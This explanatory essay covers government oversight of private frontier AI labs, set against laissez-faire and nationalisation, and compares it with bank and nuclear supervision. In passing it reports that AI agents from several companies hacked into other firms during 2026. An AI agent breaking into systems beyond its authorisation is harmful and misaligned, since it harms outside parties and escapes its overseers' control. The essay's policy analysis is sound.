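# Continuing government oversight of private frontier AI labs, between laissez-faire and nationalisation

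## Frontier AI labs, their decisions and the governments that watch them

Under continuing government oversight, frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, stay private, but a public authority examines them repeatedly and has the legal power to act on what it finds. This approach lies between laissez-faire, where the government applies only the laws that bind every company and otherwise leaves decisions to the labs, and nationalisation, where the state takes ownership of a lab and directs its work. The choice among the three is most pressing in the United States, where most of the leading labs are and where federal policy has changed direction several times since 2023.

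A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) lists five major American labs: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI lab is Google DeepMind; Microsoft; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Meta, which owns Facebook, is not on that list but also trains large models. Its chief executive signed a White House accord on frontier AI in September 2026, alongside most of the others. China also has its own labs, including Z.ai.

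Any such list rests on judgement and dates quickly, because a model that led the field two years ago may be unremarkable today. Legislators want something they can measure, so they tend to use the number of operations performed in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Reaching that number would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. A company can work out before training starts whether such a threshold will apply to it. But training methods improve, so a later model may be just as capable with fewer operations and fall below the threshold.

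### How a lab makes a model

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer feeds in enormous quantities of text, often with images and sound, and has the program predict each next fragment from what came before. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions more accurate. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer doesn't program the resulting abilities by hand, and discovers many of them only by testing the model.

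More training then turns this raw predictor into a product. Staff show the model examples of good answers, reward answers that people or other models rate highly, and set it tasks with checkable results, such as fixing software bugs. The lab also trains the model to refuse certain requests.

Labs test their models throughout development. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a security hole in a program or guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Others measure how well the safeguards hold when testers try to get help that the model should refuse. A lab can run these tests on half-trained versions as well as on the finished model. It can also arrange pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines the model before the public can use it.

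Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it. Engineers have it write code and run experiments, often as an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes current frontier models as writing their own internal code, and reports complaints from advocates of regulation that the systems work with growing autonomy while their reasoning becomes harder to follow. This stage is hard for an outside authority to oversee. The model may have wide access to the company's computers but no public users, so outsiders know little about it beyond what the company chooses to tell them.

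Developers release models in two ways. Most leading American labs keep the weights on computers they control and sell access through an app or through a connection that other companies build into their own software. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, as Z.ai did with its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026.

### The decisions at which a government could have a say

A lab makes a series of choices as it turns an idea into a product, and a public authority could claim a role in any of them.

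1. Starting a large training run. The company commits chips, electricity and money before it knows what the model will be able to do. A government that steps in here has to judge by the size of the run and by how the previous model turned out.
2. Letting the model work inside the lab. Managers settle which systems it may touch, how long it may run unattended and who watches it. Harm can occur at this stage without any release.
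3. Releasing it. This is the moment the public notices, and the one to which pre-release testing attaches.
4. Choosing who gets access. A lab may open a model to everybody, confine it to a few vetted firms, or reserve some abilities (finding software flaws, say) for users it trusts. It may also turn customers away.
5. Withdrawing it. Where the weights stay on the lab's own or rented machines, the lab can restrict the model or switch it off, at some cost to every business that has come to rely on it.
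6. Publishing the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and train the safeguards away. The lab can stop distributing its own copy but cannot recall the others.

Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. A government that worries about a model available only through an app can wait, watch and ask for changes later. If the lab publishes the weights, the government can only act before the release. Internal use falls between the two. The lab can stop it at any moment, but only if somebody notices that something has gone wrong, and by then an agent may already have acted on other people's computers. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that agents from several AI companies hacked into other firms during 2026.

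Bills in Congress have started to cover more than the release of AI models. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency.

### The public bodies

The American testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". The office took its present name in autumn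 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Documents from between the two name changes call it CAISI.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, assesses foreign models, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also defends the industry it examines, by guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

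NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Labs can decline to take part. The centre has no permanent basis in law, runs on $10 million a year and had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

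The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that does similar work, also by agreement with the companies, on about eight times CAISI's budget. Microsoft announced testing agreements with both governments in May 2026, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported. NIST also lists a pre-deployment test that the two institutes ran jointly when both still had "Safety" in their names.

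The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, including American labs. It does so under a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which lets the Commission demand information from the companies, evaluate their models and fine them.

### US federal policy from 2023 to 2026

The US government began with voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration obtained in July 2023 from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have their systems tested internally and externally before release. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their training runs to the government and share the results of safety tests. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president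 can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 on his first day back in office.

Testing continued after the change, on a voluntary basis. When Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but Tom's Hardware observed that the centre's main work stayed much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had had with it since 2024 to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026.

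The White House was by then reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead set up a voluntary route for giving the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and it ruled out reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department imposed a binding control on who could get access to certain Anthropic models by requiring export licences for them.

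On 29 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia (the leading maker of AI chips), OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments to internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

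The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 then gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure needs some care because the poll groups AI with data centres, which are unpopular for reasons that have little to do with frontier models, such as electricity bills and water.

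The majorities may not be enough to pass new rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats have neither number on their own, and Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry. Some Republicans support new rules, but AP reported on 4 December that bills and discussion drafts were circulating in the Capitol with no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

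As of early December 2026, no federal statute on frontier AI is in force. General federal laws, such as those on fraud, computer crime and exports, still apply to the labs, and some states have passed their own AI laws "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires labs to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect in January 2027. No federal law written for frontier AI requires a company to get permission before it trains a larger model, puts it to work on its own systems or publishes its weights. How much say should a government have over these decisions, and under what limits?

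## Laissez-faire, nationalisation and what lies between

The debate over government control of AI labs often conflates who owns a lab with who holds each decision right, meaning the recognised power to settle a particular matter, such as whether to release a model. In an ordinary company, decision rights follow from ownership, because shareholders elect the board, which appoints the managers who make the decisions. But a law can take one decision away from the managers without affecting the rest. For example, a drug company that owns a new medicine still can't sell it in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

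A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. In the summer of 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel but received no board seats, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores*. Ownership of a lab is therefore a fairly poor guide to who controls it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 Cairo Review essay on the American and Chinese labs, argues that the contest is really over who keeps the models, who authorises their release and who controls access to them.

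The table compares eight arrangements by owner and by who decides on a release.

| Arrangement | Owner of the lab | Who decides whether to release a model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Private shareholders | The lab, under the general law | Most American software |
| Liability only | Private shareholders | The lab, which pays damages afterwards if the model causes harm that an AI liability law covers | Proposed in the US Senate in 2026 |
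| Disclosure duties | Private shareholders | The lab, once it has published or reported what the law requires | California's frontier AI law |
| Continuing oversight | Private shareholders | The lab, unless an authority that keeps examining it steps in on a legal ground | The EU's supervision of general-purpose models |
| Licensing | Private shareholders | A public authority, which must agree first | New medicines in the United States |
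| Public-private project | Government and companies together | The project's governing body | Proposed for the United States and its allies |
| State shareholding | Private shareholders and the state | The lab's managers, subject to any votes or vetoes the state's shares carry | Intel since 2025 |
| Full nationalisation | The state | Officials, or managers they appoint | Conrail, a freight railway that the US government formed from bankrupt lines in 1976 |

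Real regimes mix the approaches in the table. A country could require a licence to publish weights but only disclosure about internal use, and leave everything else to the labs. The approaches are also not ordered by strictness, because a state that owns a tenth of a lab without votes has less say over it than a state that owns nothing but can refuse it a licence.

### Soft nationalisation

The term "soft nationalisation" entered the debate in 2024. It describes a government gradually gaining control of the frontier AI labs through many separate policies as it grows more worried about national security, while the companies stay private. The term offered an alternative to the earlier picture among people who expected Washington to take over frontier AI, which was a new Manhattan Project that merged the leading labs into one state effort.

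The government can use each lever lightly or heavily. With a lab's customers, it might start by asking for a list of the largest ones, then require identity checks, then require its approval for major contracts, and finally become the model's only distributor. With computing power, it could move from collecting reports on large clusters to capping their use, and then to allocating the chips itself. With management, it could begin by posting an official at the lab, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, then take a seat on the board, and later gain a say in choosing the chief executive. A government that uses several of these levers heavily is directing the lab, even if it owns no shares.

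An outright takeover looks less likely on this account, partly because American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead and would fear losing that lead. Google, Microsoft and Meta are also each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is so entangled with the rest of their business that buying out even the labs alone would bring years of lawsuits. If the levers already give the security agencies what they want, ownership would add expense for little gain. A severe enough crisis could still make a takeover more likely.

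Events since 2024 support the prediction of gradual control better than the assumption that Washington would avoid ownership. The Trump administration has announced 43 deals for shares or rights to acquire them, worth about $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Analysts told Mint that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

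The term "soft nationalisation" is too broad. If it includes a duty to report a training run, it also includes the regulation that banks, airlines and drug companies have faced for decades. It is more useful for cases where the levers together let the state direct a lab's work.

The Cairo Review expects the escalation to come in stages. The first is visibility, which involves mandatory reporting of incidents and large computing clusters, model evaluations and security requirements. The second is conditional permission, in which the government can hold back certain releases, limit who uses a model or restrict the publication of weights. In the third, operational integration, the lab develops classified versions, depends on defence and intelligence customers, and receives priority access to chips and electricity in return for capacity that officials direct. A formal takeover becomes a serious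 option only if all these measures fail or a crisis strikes. The process could speed up if a model crosses a recognised danger threshold, officials discover a major training run too late, the military comes to depend on the models, or there is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

In practice, the stages have not followed this order. The government was already using Anthropic's Claude in classified systems, a mark of the last stage, while no federal rule in force required labs to report training runs. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, a form of conditional permission, came before Congress had legislated for visibility. The stages are therefore more useful for classifying controls than for predicting when each will arrive.

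### "Potential nationalization" in the Senate

The Cairo Review essay credits the words "potential nationalization" to a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and treats them as an early sign of contingency planning. The phrase appeared earlier, in section 5(b)(8) of S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. Blackburn's draft came out the following March. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an Energy Department evaluation programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) confirms that the draft also has the department study the nationalisation of labs.

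The clause in S. 2938 tells the Energy Department to develop options, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, but it gives nobody the power to seize anything. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that works autonomously, equals or exceeds people at most tasks, and might change itself in ways that escape human control. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* approves of the clause as evidence that the senators take superintelligence seriously.

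The bill's other provisions would affect labs sooner. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without joining the programme, submitting to tests, and handing over code, training data and weights on request. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. This resembles a licence, but the bill gives the department no power to refuse a developer who cooperates, even if the test results are alarming, so the lab would still decide whether to release the model.

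### The talks on government shares

While senators were writing about nationalisation as a contingency, the White House was discussing part-ownership of AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed the idea to Trump in 2025, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. By June 2026 senior officials were holding preliminary talks with major AI companies about shares the companies would give up voluntarily. The returns might pay a dividend to every household.

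The officials had not agreed on where the shares should go. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a state. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea.

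Reports emerged in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Altman also suggested that the other leading labs contribute a similar share. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump was still noncommittal in the autumn, answering "I might" when TIME asked him about stakes in the two companies (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By then OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which 5% would be worth $70 billion.

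These plans were mostly about sharing money. A government could collect its dividend for years without learning anything about how a lab tests its models.

### The case for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have voting power in AI companies as well as money from them. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Roll Call (2026) reported these terms when he released the text in June. The companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill. A company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 for the fund to own half, since issuing 50 would give the fund only a third. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but their portion of the company would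 be halved.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would receive voting rights and board seats, Fortune (2026) reported. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage it, according to Newsday. Sanders puts the fund's value at about $7 trillion, so an annual dividend of 5% would come to $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. The commissioners could also use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

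The best argument for public votes is that a decision to release a powerful model affects people who own no shares in the lab and, under private ownership, have no say in it. Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but the president keeps his veto.

Another proposal is to nationalise the labs only if they fail commercially. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) note that both companies' founders promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but think market incentives now drive both labs. (Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They also doubt that the business can last, since a frontier model is very expensive to train, loses its value within months and competes with free models that are only slightly behind it. If investors give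 up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both and split them up. Research would go to public laboratories answerable to Congress, and the data centres would run like electricity or water utilities. The public could then insist on open models without advertising, and pay for one large training run instead of the several that rival companies pay for now.

Schneier and Sanders's condition hasn't been met so far, as OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target suggests. Their plan could also drive away the scientists and engineers who, they say, account for much of the labs' value, because it would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objects leave. The government could end up with the data centres and an ageing set of models.

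The strongest objection to both proposals concerns incentives. Critics whom Thubron cites warn that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. If $1,000 a year for every voter depended on AI profits, few politicians would be eager to halt a profitable model. Shareholder votes are also poorly suited to safety decisions. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't decide whether a half-trained agent may run unattended over a weekend. To use its votes well on such matters, the commission would need technical staff with regular access to the labs, which a government can have without owning shares.

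### The case for a single project

Some proposals would replace competing labs with one joint effort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured facilities. It would begin as a pilot, grow with experience and later absorb the remaining projects. Companies and countries would join to get advanced chips. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a megaproject run by one technology company or one state. His argument assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power. If methods that need less of it catch up, outsiders could train comparable models without the project's chips and would have much less reason to join.

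Security is probably the best reason for involving the state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.) A single centralised project could also pause without losing customers to a domestic rival, because it would have none.

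She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise, but warns that a careless project could do more harm than the present system. To reduce that risk, she proposes an expert board with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models, thresholds at which work must stop, internal auditors, and a protected channel for staff who disagree. A nationalised project would thus still need oversight, with the state overseeing itself instead of private companies. If the project is secret, the press, the courts and rival companies can provide less outside scrutiny.

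Hastings-Woodhouse also shows how a government could reach a similar position without buying anything. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, allows a president to control the distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. An administration that used it to reserve advanced chips for its own project would in effect ban frontier training outside that project. It is disputed whether the law could be used this way in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

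### The case for leaving the labs alone

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects both hard nationalisation, meaning outright state ownership, and soft nationalisation, by which it means equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". It mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work, and that people find out through competition among many companies. A few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading labs. If the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and methods deserved support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials.

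The history of some industries also supports R Street's position. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the board served the existing airlines so faithfully that it was best to abolish it, and he helped to do so.

This argument is stronger for AI because people increasingly get information from models, and a government with influence over the labs could shape what the models tell them. R Street points out that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An administration could similarly press a lab to change its chatbot's answers about the president.

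Most of this is an argument against state ownership and officials choosing products, and much less against inspection. R Street itself accepts broad taxes and "generally applicable regulations" as the sensible alternative, though it also counts licensing and review procedures among the evils of nationalisation. Licensing and review don't require state ownership, and a country can adopt either without the other.

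Markets are good at discovering failures that customers notice and can respond to by leaving. They do worse when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, or when a lab can't reverse its decision, such as publishing a model's weights. Courts can award damages afterwards, but only to someone who can trace the harm to a defendant able to pay.

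Giving the government no legal powers over the labs may also fail to keep it out of their affairs. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after letting him go over alleged misconduct. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that the White House had allegedly lobbied hard for his return, and Trump said publicly that he felt strongly about it. The government owned no part of Nvidia and had no formal say over who ran it. If the allegation is true, the government's lack of legal powers did little to protect the company's independence.

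### Three hard examples

If OpenAI gave the government 5% of its shares, without votes or a board seat, the state couldn't direct the lab, so this wouldn't be nationalisation. Nobody would examine the lab either, so it wouldn't be continuing oversight. But the stake would give the government a reason to care about the share price. The U.S. government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel stake, which Mint valued at as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to about $41 billion. If stopping a dangerous model knocked a tenth off OpenAI's value at $1.4 trillion, the government would lose $7 billion on its 5%. The U.S. Steel stake was different because it came with a special right to block certain decisions. The government's control depends on the rights attached to its shares, and a single share with a veto can give it more control than a large holding without one.

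A lab that earns most of its income from defence contracts is harder to classify. It is still a private company, and its customer has no legal power over its other work. But losing the contracts could ruin the lab, so the customer can also influence which uses it permits and which models it builds outside them. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about which uses the company would permit. The relationship becomes soft nationalisation when the lab could not survive refusing the customer's demands. Even then it isn't continuing oversight, because a military buyer tests whether a model suits its own purposes and has no general duty to protect the public from it.

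"Voluntary" testing that no lab dares refuse is the arrangement closest to current practice. The June 2026 order let each lab choose whether to give the government early access, for up to 30 days before release. But according to The Cairo Review, some AI executives believe that officials expect early access and constant consultation around every major launch. A lab that declined might worry about its export licences or federal contracts. If that worry is justified, the government has gained a say over releases that no law defines. A company that waited an extra month because an official seemed unhappy would have no written order to challenge, and the public could not tell whether the official was worried about cyberattacks or about a rival's launch date.

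That arrangement gives the government influence even though no statute compels anyone, so it is not laissez-faire. Testing alone does not make it oversight, because the arrangement does not limit the government's influence or assure the public that testing will continue. Semafor reported that after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop its own similar work while they put the new process in place.

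### A definition of the middle path

Continuing oversight is a middle path between laissez-faire and nationalisation. A frontier lab stays in private ownership, and its managers make its decisions by default. A standing public authority examines the lab repeatedly, but may intervene only with the powers and on the grounds set out in a statute, within limits that a court can enforce.

Private ownership here means that the state neither controls the lab's board nor holds a special share with a veto. A lab still counts as privately owned if the government holds a small non-voting stake, although the stake gives the government a financial reason to oversee it less strictly.

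An authority is standing if a statute creates it and gives it staff, money and a duty to keep examining the same labs, both during and between crises. The Commerce Department's testing centre doesn't qualify, because it has no permanent basis in law and the administration can order it to stop work.

The list of powers has to specify what the authority may see and what it may order for each decision the lab makes. A legislature might let the authority inspect, at any time, records of how the lab uses its models internally, delay a release for a fixed number of days, and require the lab to get approval before publishing weights. The lab keeps any power not on the list. Requiring the lab to get permission for every model would be licensing.

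The last condition protects the lab, and everyone who relies on it, from the authority. The lab can challenge an order before a judge, who can ask for the legal basis and the evidence and cancel the order if either is missing.

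## How continuing oversight differs from a rule made once

A rule sets out in advance what companies must or must not do, and stays the same until somebody amends it. Under supervision, an official returns to the same company at intervals, reads records that the public never sees, and decides after each visit what to ask next. Continuing oversight needs both, because the authority gets its powers from a statute but has to use them on problems the legislature didn't foresee.

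Suppose legislators worry about AI agents that work unattended inside labs. They could forbid any agent to run for more than 24 hours without a human review. Every lab would know what the rule required, and an official with a grudge against one lab couldn't insist on a review after six hours. But a lab could restart its agents every 23 hours and never review anything. A supervisor who visited the lab would notice the restarts, and could ask what the agents had been doing and who had read the logs.

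Rules are also slow to change. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the rule can bind anyone, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this process may be too slow for AI even if Congress gives an agency the power to approve each model.

Supervision requires someone to read a lab's answers and then choose new questions. A law that only makes the lab file the same form every January is still a rule, even though the filing repeats.

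### Bank supervision

American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government joined them after 1863. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why banks need supervisors as well as rules. Nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental regulator can measure a factory's emissions. The rules therefore limit things that officials can count, above all capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

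Banks adapt to whatever regulators measure. The first international capital rules required no capital against credit lines (promises to lend on request) of up to a year, and some capital against longer ones. Banks then set many credit lines to last just under a year. Regulators later closed that gap, and some banks now reportedly offer "uncommitted" lines while informally assuring customers that they will lend the money. Those lines don't appear in formal reports, so only someone with access to the bank can spot them.

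Supervision of a large bank goes roughly as follows.

1. A dedicated team follows the bank all year, with access to its internal records and regular contact with its managers.
2. About once a year, the supervisors complete an examination and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. The bank also gets an overall rating.
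3. A bank with a low rating has to plan how to fix the weakness. It may also pay more for deposit insurance and need approval to change its directors or senior managers.
4. If the problem is serious or persists, the agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove the officials responsible.

Supervisors keep the ratings confidential because news of a bad one could cause a bank run. That secrecy makes the supervisors hard to judge. The public usually learns how they handled a bank only after it has failed, when an inspector general publishes a report.

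Federal bank supervisors gained intermediate powers late. In the 19th century, the supervisor could close a national bank for breaking the law, but closure was often too drastic to justify the lost lending, and banks knew it. Congress added the power to issue orders against unsafe practices in 1966 and the power to impose fines in 1978. A government that could only ban an AI model or do nothing would be in a similar position to the 19th-century supervisor.

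Banking is a less helpful model for deciding how much safety to demand. Tarullo points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so officials have had to decide for themselves. Supervision also depends on staff in a way that a statute doesn't. The Federal Reserve, one of the three federal agencies that supervise banks, announced in 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff by 30%. A capital rule stays in force after such a cut, but fewer people are left to notice how banks are getting around it.

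### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and posts its own inspectors at the power plants. It began posting them in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A resident inspector has an office at the plant and can go almost anywhere on the site without asking first.

On an ordinary day the inspector reads the control room's logs from the night before, listens to the managers plan the day's work, and walks through part of the plant. The inspector might then watch a crew test a backup pump, and come back a week later to see whether they repaired a valve that stuck during the test. Specialists in subjects such as fire protection and radiation also visit. The operator sends the NRC performance figures every quarter, including the number of unplanned shutdowns.

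When inspectors find a problem, the NRC grades its importance to safety as green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious. Worse grades bring more inspections and attention from more senior officials, and the commission can order a plant to shut down. The operator's managers, not the inspectors, still run the reactor and remain responsible for their decisions.

The NRC publishes most of its findings, so residents and journalists can follow a plant's record while it is still operating. Bank regulators have more reason to keep their grades confidential, because publishing a bad one could cause a run on the bank. Publishing findings about an AI lab would probably do little harm in most cases, but a report that described an unrepaired security hole or a way around a model's safeguards could help an attacker.

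In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put nuclear regulation at the most intensive end of what labs could face, with transparency duties at the other end. They point out that nuclear plants also need a licence for each site, security clearances for personnel and formal training for operators. A government could send inspectors to labs without requiring a licence, but their job would be harder because nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with its licence and supporting documents, which describe how each safety system should work.

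### Where frontier AI differs

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, compared with more than 4,000 banks in the country. A government would need only 200 examiners to put 20 in each of ten labs. But bank supervisors can compare a bank with hundreds of similar ones, while an examiner at a lab would have only a handful of rivals for comparison, each with its own methods and secrets. Even a few companies can also outgrow their supervisors. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) lists the growing size and complexity of large banks among the trends that are outpacing supervisory teams.

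AI examiners would also have no settled standards to apply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. A version of Illinois's bill published by the state's General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That wording leaves open whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is acceptable. A supervisor could start work before anyone settles such questions, and help to settle them by comparing what different labs do. Until they are settled, much would depend on the examiner's judgement.

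AI can also cause harm outside the country whose examiners have access to the lab. A criminal in one country could use a model that runs in a second country to attack a hospital in a third. Banks pose a similar problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Basel Committee brings together authorities from 28 jurisdictions to agree on common standards, while each country still supervises its own banks. AI has no equivalent body or comparable standards, and such a body would be harder to build. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI development than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

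Speed of change may be the largest difference. A reactor changes little between January and December, so a finding from January is still useful in December. AI systems change much faster, so an audit of one can quickly go out of date.

### How much can change between two audits

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

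METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

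If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as long. For any other interval, the growth is 2 raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time. The table shows how many times longer the tasks become between two examinations.

| Time between examinations | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
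|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 17 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Six months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Three months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 45 days | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

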